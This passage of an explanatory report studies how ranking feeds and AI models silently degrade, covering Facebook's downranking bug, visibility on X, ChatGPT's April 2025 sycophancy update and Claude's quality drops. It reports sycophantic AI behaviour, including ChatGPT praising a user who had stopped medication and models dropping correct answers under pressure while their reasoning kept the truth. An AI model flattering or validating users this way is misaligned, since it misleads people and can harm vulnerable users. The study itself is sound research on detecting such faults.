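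Some small airlines tried to avoid provoking United. Correspondence in the Board's record suggests that Air Florida agreed to warn United before entering any new market, and that Jet America promised at least twice not to be a "low cost" airline. An airline in that position might recognise the bias at once and decide not to mention it. Complaining as one of eleven was probably safer than complaining alone.

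Co-hosts had a different reason to keep quiet. They paid the owner a fee for better positions, so they knew about the bias and gained from it.

Competitors also complain about rankings that are fair. Every site that falls in a search engine's results has a motive to allege bias, including sites that fell because they got worse. Complaints may well increase when a search engine improves its spam filter. A complaint is therefore a reason to investigate, but the investigator still needs something to compare the ranking with, such as the site's rank on other search engines, a record of its earlier rank, or results from an experiment that changes only the site's position.

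Some kinds of drift harm users without harming any seller. If a reservation system had listed the most expensive flights first, regardless of airline, every airline could have gained from the higher fares. A budget airline might have objected, but on a route without one, only passengers would have been harmed, and they never saw the screen.

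## A feed that promoted what it should have demoted: Facebook, 2019 to 2022

Facebook's own engineers noticed that its feed had begun to favour posts it was supposed to demote, and the public found out because someone leaked their report. A company that falls in a search ranking has a reason to investigate, but here the accounts behind the posts gained from the fault, and everyone else probably lost too little individually to complain.

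### How downranking works

Facebook's software gives each post that could appear in a person's feed a relevance score and uses the scores to order the feed. New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* explains that downranking, or demotion, moves a post lower in the feed without removing it. People who scroll far enough can still find the post, but fewer people see it.

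One use of downranking is to limit false stories. Facebook pays around 80 organisations to check posts and demotes those they rate false, according to The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022), a report from the news agency AFP, which is one of the paid checkers. The size of a demotion can depend on how often the account has broken the rules before and how confident the software is in its prediction, according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025). (Meta is Facebook's parent company.)

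If downranking stops working, the feed still shows real posts from real accounts in a plausible order, so the failure is silent.

### Months of unexplained surges

In October 2021, Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. Accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting false stories were getting up to 30% more views, when the software should have been demoting them. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks but kept returning until they fixed the ranking on 11 March 2022. They also found that the software had failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. These details come from The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which is based on a leaked report.

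The bug itself dated from 2019, but had no noticeable effect until the first surge. Four periods therefore need separating.

| Period | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the bug's introduction to its first noticeable effect | 2019 to October 2021 | 21 to 34 months |
| From that effect to the first internal sign | Both in October 2021 | Less than a month |
| From the first sign to the repair | October 2021 to 11 March 2022 | Between four and five and a half months |
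| From the repair to public knowledge | 11 to 31 March 2022 | 20 days |

Engineers noticed that something was wrong less than a month after the bug first affected users, though the bug was at least 21 months old by then. The public learned of the failure five to six months after the engineers did, and might have learned much later without the leak. Meta's public log of changes and corrections to its demotion rules, *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025), has no entry about the failure.

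Facebook detected the problem quickly because fact-checkers had already labelled the offending accounts, and the company could compare how many views those accounts got from week to week. Facebook could see from the counts that something had changed, but not why. As with the Brigham's thyroid alert, the cause was much older than its first effect, so looking for a recent change would not have helped. A surge that comes and goes is also hard to debug, because an engineer who tries a fix just before the surge subsides may think the fix worked.

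The Verge saw no sign of malicious intent, so this was degradation.

### Meta's account and the engineers' account

The engineers called the incident a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that it had exposed as many as half of all feed views to potential "integrity risks". Facebook rated it at the second-highest level on its scale for technical emergencies.

Meta confirmed the bug but disputed how serious it was. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, told The Verge that the company had "detected inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", which coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics. He said the bug had no meaningful, long-term impact on those metrics and did not affect posts that broke the rules badly enough to be deleted. The Jakarta Post reported that he also said The Verge had "vastly overstated" the problem, because most posts are not eligible for downranking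 and because other protections, such as fact-check labels, kept working.

Both accounts could be accurate. "Half of all views" may mean that the faulty software helped to rank half of what people saw, rather than that half of it was harmful. If one view in 1,000 is of a post from a repeat offender, a 30% increase adds only three views in every 10,000. But if people view a billion posts a day, that adds 300,000 views of those accounts every day. Osborne's "long-term" also allows for a daily count that rises for five months and then returns to normal.

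Nobody outside the company can tell which description is fairer. *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) lists what remained unknown, including how many posts the bug promoted, how many extra views they got and which kinds of post benefited most. Osborne offered no data to support his claim that the effect was small.

### Why users could not notice

Two drivers going from the same station to the same airport can compare their routes, but two Facebook users can learn little from comparing their feeds, because each feed depends on the user's friends, groups and past behaviour. If one person sees more dubious health stories than the other, the ranking may have failed, or that person may have a relative who shares them. To tell which, the user would need to see the feed they would have had at the same moment if the software had worked. Nobody has a copy of that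 feed, and Facebook would have to run the correct software alongside the faulty version to produce it.

Meta now demotes some borderline posts only for people who prefer not to see them, so when a post appears in one person's feed but not another's, the difference may be intentional.

Users also can't work out what they should see from the list of accounts they follow. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) report that about half of the posts in a user's timeline on X, formerly Twitter, come from accounts the user doesn't follow. To get around personalisation, they set up 120 test accounts, whose behaviour they controlled, and recorded what X showed to each.

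The change on Facebook was also small for any one person. Someone who normally saw ten posts a month from repeat offenders would have seen about 13 at the peak. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, asked "How would we even know?" when speaking to The Verge about accidental faults of this kind.

### What people noticed when researchers reordered their feeds

The Facebook case can't show how many users would have noticed if they had been paying attention. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) come closer to an answer in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, because they deliberately changed people's feeds. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, they recruited 1,256 X users who were Democrats or Republicans. Each participant installed a browser extension that could reorder their feed as it loaded. A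 language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules.

The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved the hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. Compared with the controls, exposure to such posts fell by 91% in the first group and rose by 23% in the second. The 23% rise is close to the 30% peak on Facebook.

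Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X. The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports the share who said they had noticed no effect.

| Experiment | Reordered feed | Ordinary feed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 73.4% | 76.4% |
| More hostile posts | 72.9% | 73.7% |

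The people whose feeds had changed answered almost exactly like those whose feeds had not. Some participants reported a change, but often one the researchers hadn't made. About 4% said they saw more political posts, and they were spread evenly across the groups. The researchers also trained a program to predict from each person's comments whether the extension had reordered their feed, and it did about as well as chance.

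These participants had more reason to be suspicious than ordinary users, since they had consented to have their feeds modified (Stanford University, 2025). But a week is short, and the question was about the extension, so someone who noticed angrier posts and blamed the election could truthfully have answered no.

The reordering still affected them. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 points colder. Time on X, reposts and likes showed no statistically significant change, so a company that watched only those measures would probably have missed the shift in feeling too.

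People are better at spotting a changed feed when they can compare it with the original. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reordered people's own X feeds to favour values they had chosen, such as caring or achievement. They showed each person the new feed beside the original without saying which was which. Participants could tell the two apart, although less well when the new ranking combined many values. On average, the two orders were almost unrelated, so the study doesn't show that people would spot a subtle change, even with both feeds in front of them.

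A warning may not help much if people have nothing to compare the feed with. In *Outer Limits*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) replaced the text, pictures and comments of Reddit posts in participants' browsers and told some of the 219 participants that the posts might have been altered. Participants who got the warning still rated the altered posts about as normal as authentic ones. The study could rule out a medium-sized difference in the ratings but not a small one, and it changed the posts' content rather than their order.

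Correcting a ranking may not undo its effects. Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, describes a 2026 study in *Nature*, led by Germain Gauthier, in which 4,965 X users spent seven weeks with either the ranked feed or a chronological one. The ranked feed led people to follow more right-leaning accounts, and they kept following them after switching back. If Facebook's surges brought misinformation accounts new followers in the same way, those followers would have remained after 11 March, which Meta's statement about its metrics doesn't address.

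### What outsiders can learn from public counts

Outsiders can't see other people's feeds, but X publishes how many views, likes and reposts each post gets, and a change in the ranking may show up in those counts. In 2024, Graham and Andrejevic used them to examine posts by Elon Musk, X's owner, from January to late October of that year.

They looked for a structural break, which is a date after which a series of numbers settles at a different level. The researcher doesn't choose the date in advance. One way to find it is a cumulative sum like the one for hospital alerts, except that it compares each day's figure with the average for the whole period instead of an expected count:

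*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + (*x*ₜ − *x̄*)

Here *x*ₜ is the figure for day *t* and *x̄* is the overall average. Suppose a person's posts get 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20 views on six successive days. The average is 15, so the running total of the differences from it is −5, −10, −15, −10, −5, 0. The total stops falling and starts rising after the third day, when daily views went from 10 to 20. A statistical test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a turn that large.

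The break in Musk's figures came around 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Donald Trump for president. Interest in politics was rising everywhere, so the researchers also compared Musk's increase with that of other prominent political accounts, a method called difference-in-differences. The last column below divides Musk's growth by theirs.

| Measure | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
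|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 1.52 times |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 1.34 times |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 1.24 times |

Views jumped the most in relative terms. That could be because the feed pushed Musk's posts to people who weren't especially keen on them, or because a news story drew casual onlookers.

A gunman tried to assassinate Trump on 13 July, and Musk endorsed Trump shortly afterwards. The comparison with other accounts works only if Musk's audience would otherwise have grown at the same rate as theirs, but the owner of a social network who endorses a candidate on the day of an assassination attempt is likely to attract unusual attention. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the paper never mentions the shooting.

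In a second analysis, Graham and Andrejevic compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones, using 56,184 posts. Iyer (2024) reports in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* that after a break on 14 July, the Republican-leaning accounts gained more views, but not significantly more retweets. The accounts weren't well matched, because the Democrats were politicians while the Republicans were commentators and Donald Trump Jr. X had also restricted researchers' access to data, so some posts may be missing. Graham and Andrejevic say that nobody can be sure of the cause without seeing inside the company.

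*Friends as Sensors* (Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, compared randomly chosen X users with the accounts those users retweeted, which tend to be far more prominent. Between June and October 2024, views per post for right-leaning news rose about 2.5-fold among the prominent accounts and stayed flat among the random users. A general surge of interest in right-leaning news should have raised views for both groups, but the random users shared few such links, so their flat line is weak evidence against one. The rise was also gradual, at about 2% every three days, which doesn't look like the result of a single change on 13 July. X may have changed its ranking, or audiences may have turned to big accounts during the campaign. Angermaier and colleagues conclude that both "leave the same footprint in impression counts".

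Public counts are more convincing when evidence from inside the company supports them. In February 2023, Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his posts after one about the Super Bowl did worse than a similar one from President Joe Biden. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) found an abnormal jump in views of Musk's posts from 13 to 16 February 2023, and none in Biden's. Total interactions with Musk's posts rose, but people were no more likely to interact with each post they saw, as one would expect if the posts were just reaching more people. If the reports are right, the system's owner manipulated it.

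A ranked feed can also be compared with a chronological one, which shows what a person would see without the ranking. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) counted how often each author appeared in participants' ranked Twitter timelines and subtracted how often they appeared in the chronological ones. The difference was much larger for Elon Musk than for any other account, although he denied receiving special treatment. Ranking by engagement favours popular authors, so the difference alone doesn't prove there was a special rule for him.

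Musk had offered outsiders a more direct check. In a March 2023 post quoted in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), he promised that publishing X's ranking code would let anyone work out, with reasonable accuracy, what users would probably see. But published code helps only if it matches the code that is running. When Pixel Envy looked in 2024, the public version showed no changes since July 2023, so outsiders couldn't use it to tell whether X had altered its ranking in July 2024.

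## An assistant that became too agreeable: ChatGPT, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made the assistant flatter its users and agree with them far more than before. The company withdrew the update within days because so many people complained. This fault was easier to notice than a change in how a feed ranks posts, because anyone who has just typed out a deliberately silly business idea can tell that it doesn't deserve praise.

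Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. In the simplest case, a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for a broader kind, in which the model affirms the user's actions or self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the reply contradicts them but still tells them what they hoped to hear. Social sycophancy is harder to detect because personal questions rarely have a correct answer to compare with the reply.

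OpenAI did not intend the change, so this was degradation.

### From release to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's own dates, and press reports show what users were posting at the time.

| Date | Users | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | | Begins releasing the update |
| 25 April | Someone on X complains that the model is a "yes-man" | Finishes the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agrees with the complaint |
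| 27 April | Screenshots of extravagant praise are spreading | Concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its instructions that night |
| 28 April | Posts show the model encouraging delusions | Begins restoring the previous version |
| 29 April | | Finishes the rollback for free users and publishes a short explanation |
| 2 May | | Publishes a fuller explanation |

The emergency fix on Sunday night was a new system prompt, the set of instructions a model receives before each conversation. Engineers can change it much faster than they can replace the model.

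The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) reports Altman's 25 April reply. The detection lag was one day if that reply counts as recognition, and three days by the company's account. Altman told the public about the problem on 27 April, so the disclosure lag was at most two days.

Many of the posts described small experiments. One user asked, in deliberately bad spelling, what the model thought their IQ was, and got an estimate of 130 to 145. VentureBeat (2025) reported that another user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking their medication and left their family, who were sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." These users could judge the replies because they knew what a sensible assistant should have answered. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic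 Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that people also checked ChatGPT against other sources, including rival assistants, Google searches, books and earlier releases of ChatGPT.

Some people noticed the problem without running any tests. An X user wrote that their sister, who was not technical, had complained of constant validation and was finding it hard to trust the model.

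### How the training went wrong

OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover different qualities, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. A simple version with two signals is

*R* = (1 − *w*) × *q* + *w* × *a*

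Here *q* is the score from the main signal, *a* is the score for user approval, and *w* is the weight on approval. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher overall when *w* is 0.2 (0.74 to 0.58), but the flattering one scores higher when *w* is 0.5 (0.70 to 0.65). The two tie when *w* is about 0.43, so a modest change near that point can reverse which answer the model learns to favor.

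The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

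On 28 April, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had instead blamed a system prompt with unintended effects. The prompt and the training may both have contributed. But OpenAI had already changed the prompt by then and still later replaced the model, which suggests that the training mattered more.

Thumbs ratings are useful when the user can judge the answer, for example by running the code and seeing it crash. But a user who asks whether to leave their partner can judge only whether they like the reply, and people tend to like replies that take their side.

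### The checks that missed it

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and the results of its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths and coding, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm that malicious users might do, but this update put ordinary users at risk when they asked for advice.

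OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users, leaves others with the old one and compares the results. The company looked at thumbs ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people preferred, and how much they used the product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said users in the test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

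This test had the same weakness as a second display on a ship's bridge. Training had rewarded the model for answers that users approved of, and the test then measured whether users approved. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well at both. (Other signals also stop being good checks once a model is trained on them.)

An average rating can hide a small, angry minority, which may be why people in the test liked a version that the public then hated. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in 10,000 of them disliked the flattery enough to post about it, that would be 50,000 people, enough for an outcry. A test with 100,000 users would include about ten such people, too few to noticeably change the average rating.

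In the remaining check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk to each new model to see whether it behaves as it should. According to OpenAI, some testers felt that the model was slightly off and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees told them that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If the employees are right, people inside OpenAI recognised the fault before it reached the public, so the company's detection lag was zero.

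Managers relied on a good test result and released the update even though a group of experts was uneasy about it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good, and to announce subtle updates as well as large ones.

### Drift that users like

A driver who learns that a route was ten minutes too long is annoyed, but someone whose assistant takes their side in a quarrel may be pleased and stay pleased. When that happens, complaints and ratings don't reveal that the assistant has become too agreeable, because users like the same behavior that harms them.

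Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had voted that the writer was at fault in all of these posts, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

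In one of their experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In their written comments, they called the AI objective or fair about as often as the other group did.

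The comparison somewhat exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the other version condemned people's behaviour instead of staying neutral, and some of the preference may have been dislike of being told off. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used a neutral AI for comparison. The harm described in its title is to people's dealings with one another, so ratings of the chatbot wouldn't measure it.

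*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, studied ordinary use by having a language model classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could disempower the user: by giving them false beliefs, by replacing their moral judgment with the model's, or by leading them to act against their own values. Severe cases of the first kind, such as confirming a delusion, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The most common cause was sycophantic validation rather than invented facts.

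The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern changed when the text suggested that harm had occurred.

| What the conversation showed | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Potential for any of the three kinds of harm | Above average |
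| The user had acted against their own values | Below average |
| The user had adopted the model's moral judgment against their own values | Below average |
| The user had come to hold a false belief | Above average |

Users who had sent a message drafted by Claude often regretted it and told Claude so. But a person who has adopted a false belief does not know that anything went wrong, and so continues to approve of Claude's responses. Ratings therefore revealed the harm only after users had discovered it themselves.

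These ratings come from the few users who press the buttons, and each one covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. Even so, if people disliked this kind of conversation at the time, it should have received fewer thumbs-up than average.

Companies often train a preference model to predict which answers people will like, and then use its scores as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick one. Picking from more replies barely changed the share that were disempowering. The preference model wasn't steering Claude towards disempowering replies as strongly as raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have, but it wasn't preventing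 them either.

### Whether users really caught it in three days

HH followed a series of updates that had already made ChatGPT more flattering, so the dates in April make users look like a more dependable safeguard than they were.

Reddit users had complained of a "praise bias" at the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI released another update on 27 March, and *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported on 22 April, two days before HH, that the March update had made the model sycophantic. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* quotes a complaint from 18 April: "ChatGPT is suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met." The "yes-man" post that Altman answered on 25 April may also have been about the March version, since it described how the model had felt "lately". The 18 April complaint appeared 22 days after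 the March update, and Altman acknowledged the problem 29 days after it.

The rollback then restored the March version, known as GG. OpenAI told users that it was more balanced, which was true compared with HH. But Altman had blamed "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A less validating default model, GPT-5, did not arrive until August, more than four months after GG first appeared.

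The earliest sign had reached OpenAI in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked staff to look into it. Because the emails were full of praise, a company that counted complaints would have missed them or treated them as good news. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Nobody can attribute these cases to one version of the model, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

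HH was easy to catch because the change was sudden and crude. Suppose a person gets five answers a day, and the share containing undeserved praise jumps overnight from 10% to 50%. They go from one such answer every two days to two or three a day, and they still remember last week's conversations well enough to compare. If the same rise takes 40 weeks, at one percentage point a week, the average number of such answers goes from 3.5 a week to 3.85 in the first week. Nobody would notice that, and by the end the user would have a different idea of what a normal answer is.

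Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) provides the best evidence on what would happen to ratings during such a slide. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. They tested each version's general knowledge and whether it kept to the truth while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

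| Version | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction relative to the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53% | 82% | 0 |
| No special instructions | 54% | 60% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | +0.52 |

If a model's behavior changed from that in the first row to that in the second, satisfaction would rise while accuracy under pressure fell by 22 points. If it then changed to that in the bottom row, accuracy would fall by another 51 points, but satisfaction would stay about the same, because neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the one without special instructions. Scores on the knowledge test wouldn't reveal either change. An engineer looking at test scores and user ratings would conclude that the model had improved and then stayed the same.

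With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small fall in satisfaction. It also measured accuracy on factual questions but satisfaction in discussions of opinion. Users might have rated the model lower if they had noticed it abandoning a fact, but they would have needed to know the fact to notice.

Anthropic's rated conversations may contain a real example of slow change. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. Sharma and colleagues found this only by going back over stored conversations with a single set of criteria. They could see the trend in half a million conversations, but could not establish whether the assistant or its users had changed. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the rise took months, and Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined with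 each generation of its models. Different people may also have begun leaving feedback or confiding in Claude.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Companies now test for sycophancy, but recent models still give in when a user keeps arguing. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a mistaken user who made a new argument at every turn, for up to 25 turns. Each conversation began with a question that assumed either a stereotype or something false, such as that traffic lights weigh the cars waiting at them. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's mistaken view.

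| Model | False claims, by turn 5 | False claims, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Few users argue a point for 25 turns, so these figures don't measure how often the models give way in everyday use. A small part of the false-claims figures reflects ignorance rather than giving way, because the models did not start with the correct position on 2% to 8% of those questions. The increase between turns 5 and 25 is more informative. GPT-5.6 Terra would have had a perfect score on stereotypes in a five-turn test, but it gave way on a fifth of them later.

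The researchers could read some models' written reasoning. In 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed, that reasoning still contained the correct position when the model gave in. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to correct it, but the correction was missing from the reply, which was all the user saw.

The result also depends on how the user pushes back. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 short exchanges with 11 models, mostly about moral judgments. Sometimes the user stated the opposite opinion, and sometimes the user just questioned the answer. A model's rank on one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to its rank on the other (the average correlation was −0.01). A fairly confident opposing opinion raised the rate at which GPT-5-mini changed its verdict by 38 percentage points,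 while a mild challenge raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. Neither kind of pressure changed the rate for Claude Opus 5. A company that tracked only one kind of pressure across updates could see a steady score while its model became much easier to sway with the other.

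## An assistant that got worse at its work: Claude, 2025 and 2026

Users could recognise ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 from a single reply, but a rise in an assistant's error rate is harder to notice. Even a good assistant makes mistakes, so an extra one looks like bad luck. The error rate of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, rose twice, in August and September 2025 and in March and April 2026. Both times, users complained for weeks before Anthropic could explain what was wrong. Many of them were programmers who used Claude Code, a program that lets Claude read, edit and run code on their computers.

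### Three bugs in a month

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), written by Sam McAllister, traces the first episode to three bugs in the systems that run Claude's models. The models themselves had not changed.

| Bug | What went wrong | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long documents | 5 August | 4 September |
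| Corrupted output | Stray Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious errors | 25 August | 2 September |
| Word choice | The software sometimes threw away the model's best choice of next word | About 25 August | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model |

The routing fix took longer to reach customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds. FAUN.dev, a news site for developers, dates the fix to 16 September on Google's cloud and 18 September on Amazon's.

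The word-choice bug came from a fault in the tool that translates code for Google's chips. A language model writes a fragment of a word at a time. It gives every possible next fragment a probability, and the software picks from the few most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic's software found those few by an approximate method, and the fault sometimes made this method leave out the most likely fragment.

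The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across its servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the episode had at least one request sent to the wrong server.

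The share of users affected is much larger than the share of requests affected because each person sends many requests. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). But the requests weren't independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. One programmer could therefore get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague got none, and each would have good reason to doubt the other's account.

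Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic started investigating late that month, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. In its first public notice, which IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) dates to 29 August, the company said only that a larger model, Opus 4.1, had given worse answers to some requests between 25 and 28 August. It told users about the routing bug on 9 September, in a status update titled *Model output quality* (2025), and thanked them for the detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs. Anthropic found the routing bug by 4 September at the latest, so the detection lag was at most 30 days. Users heard about the bug roughly five days after the fix.

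### Complaints against background noise

Anthropic later admitted that the faults had gone unnoticed inside the company for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, because some users of a popular assistant complain every day.

Suppose 100,000 people use an assistant daily. On a normal day 1,000 of them complain, and the number varies by about 100 from day to day. If a fault affects 0.8% of users and one in ten of those complains, the company receives 80 extra complaints, which is less than the usual variation. If the fault affects 16% of users, the company receives 1,600 extra complaints and would almost certainly notice them. This fits the order of events in 2025, when complaints began in early August but Anthropic didn't investigate until late in the month.

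Unusual complaints are also better evidence of a fault than common ones. People say every day that an assistant seems stupid, but they almost never say that it put Thai characters into an English sentence, so a few such reports are enough to show that something is broken. Anthropic removed the fault that caused the stray characters after eight days, while the routing bug lasted 30. Three bugs are too few to prove that unusual symptoms lead to faster fixes, and the routing bug was also rarer to begin with.

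The bugs also overlapped, and they caused different symptoms in different models on different machines. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that this produced a "confusing mix of reports". An engineer looking for a single cause would have found that no candidate explained most of the complaints.

Many users already suspected Anthropic of secretly running a cheaper version of Claude when demand was high, which would have been manipulation. The blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) describes Opus 4.1 losing track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words, and calls on the company to publish its change logs and routing percentages. Willison's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic's reply that it never reduces quality because of "demand,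 time of day, or server load". Anthropic gave a specific technical cause for each bug, which makes accidental degradation the better explanation, although outsiders can't inspect its servers.

### Three more faults in spring 2026

The second episode also had three causes, all in the software around the model. The dates come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026.

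| Change | Began | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

The first change reduced how long Claude thinks by default. Claude can work through a problem in writing before it answers, and doing more of this generally gives better results but takes longer. Some users had complained in February that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given only slightly worse results on most tasks, with much less waiting.

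Claude Code displayed a notice about the new default, and people who read it could change the setting back, but some users missed it. One programmer wrote in a Hacker News discussion that he learned of the change only after the quality of Claude's work "nosedived", and he lost about a day as a result. For users like him, the change was drift. Anthropic lowered the effort on purpose but expected most users to be better off, so this was closer to degradation than to manipulation. Users had some reason to wonder whether latency was the only motive, because less thinking also uses less computing power. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company admitted demand had stretched its infrastructure.

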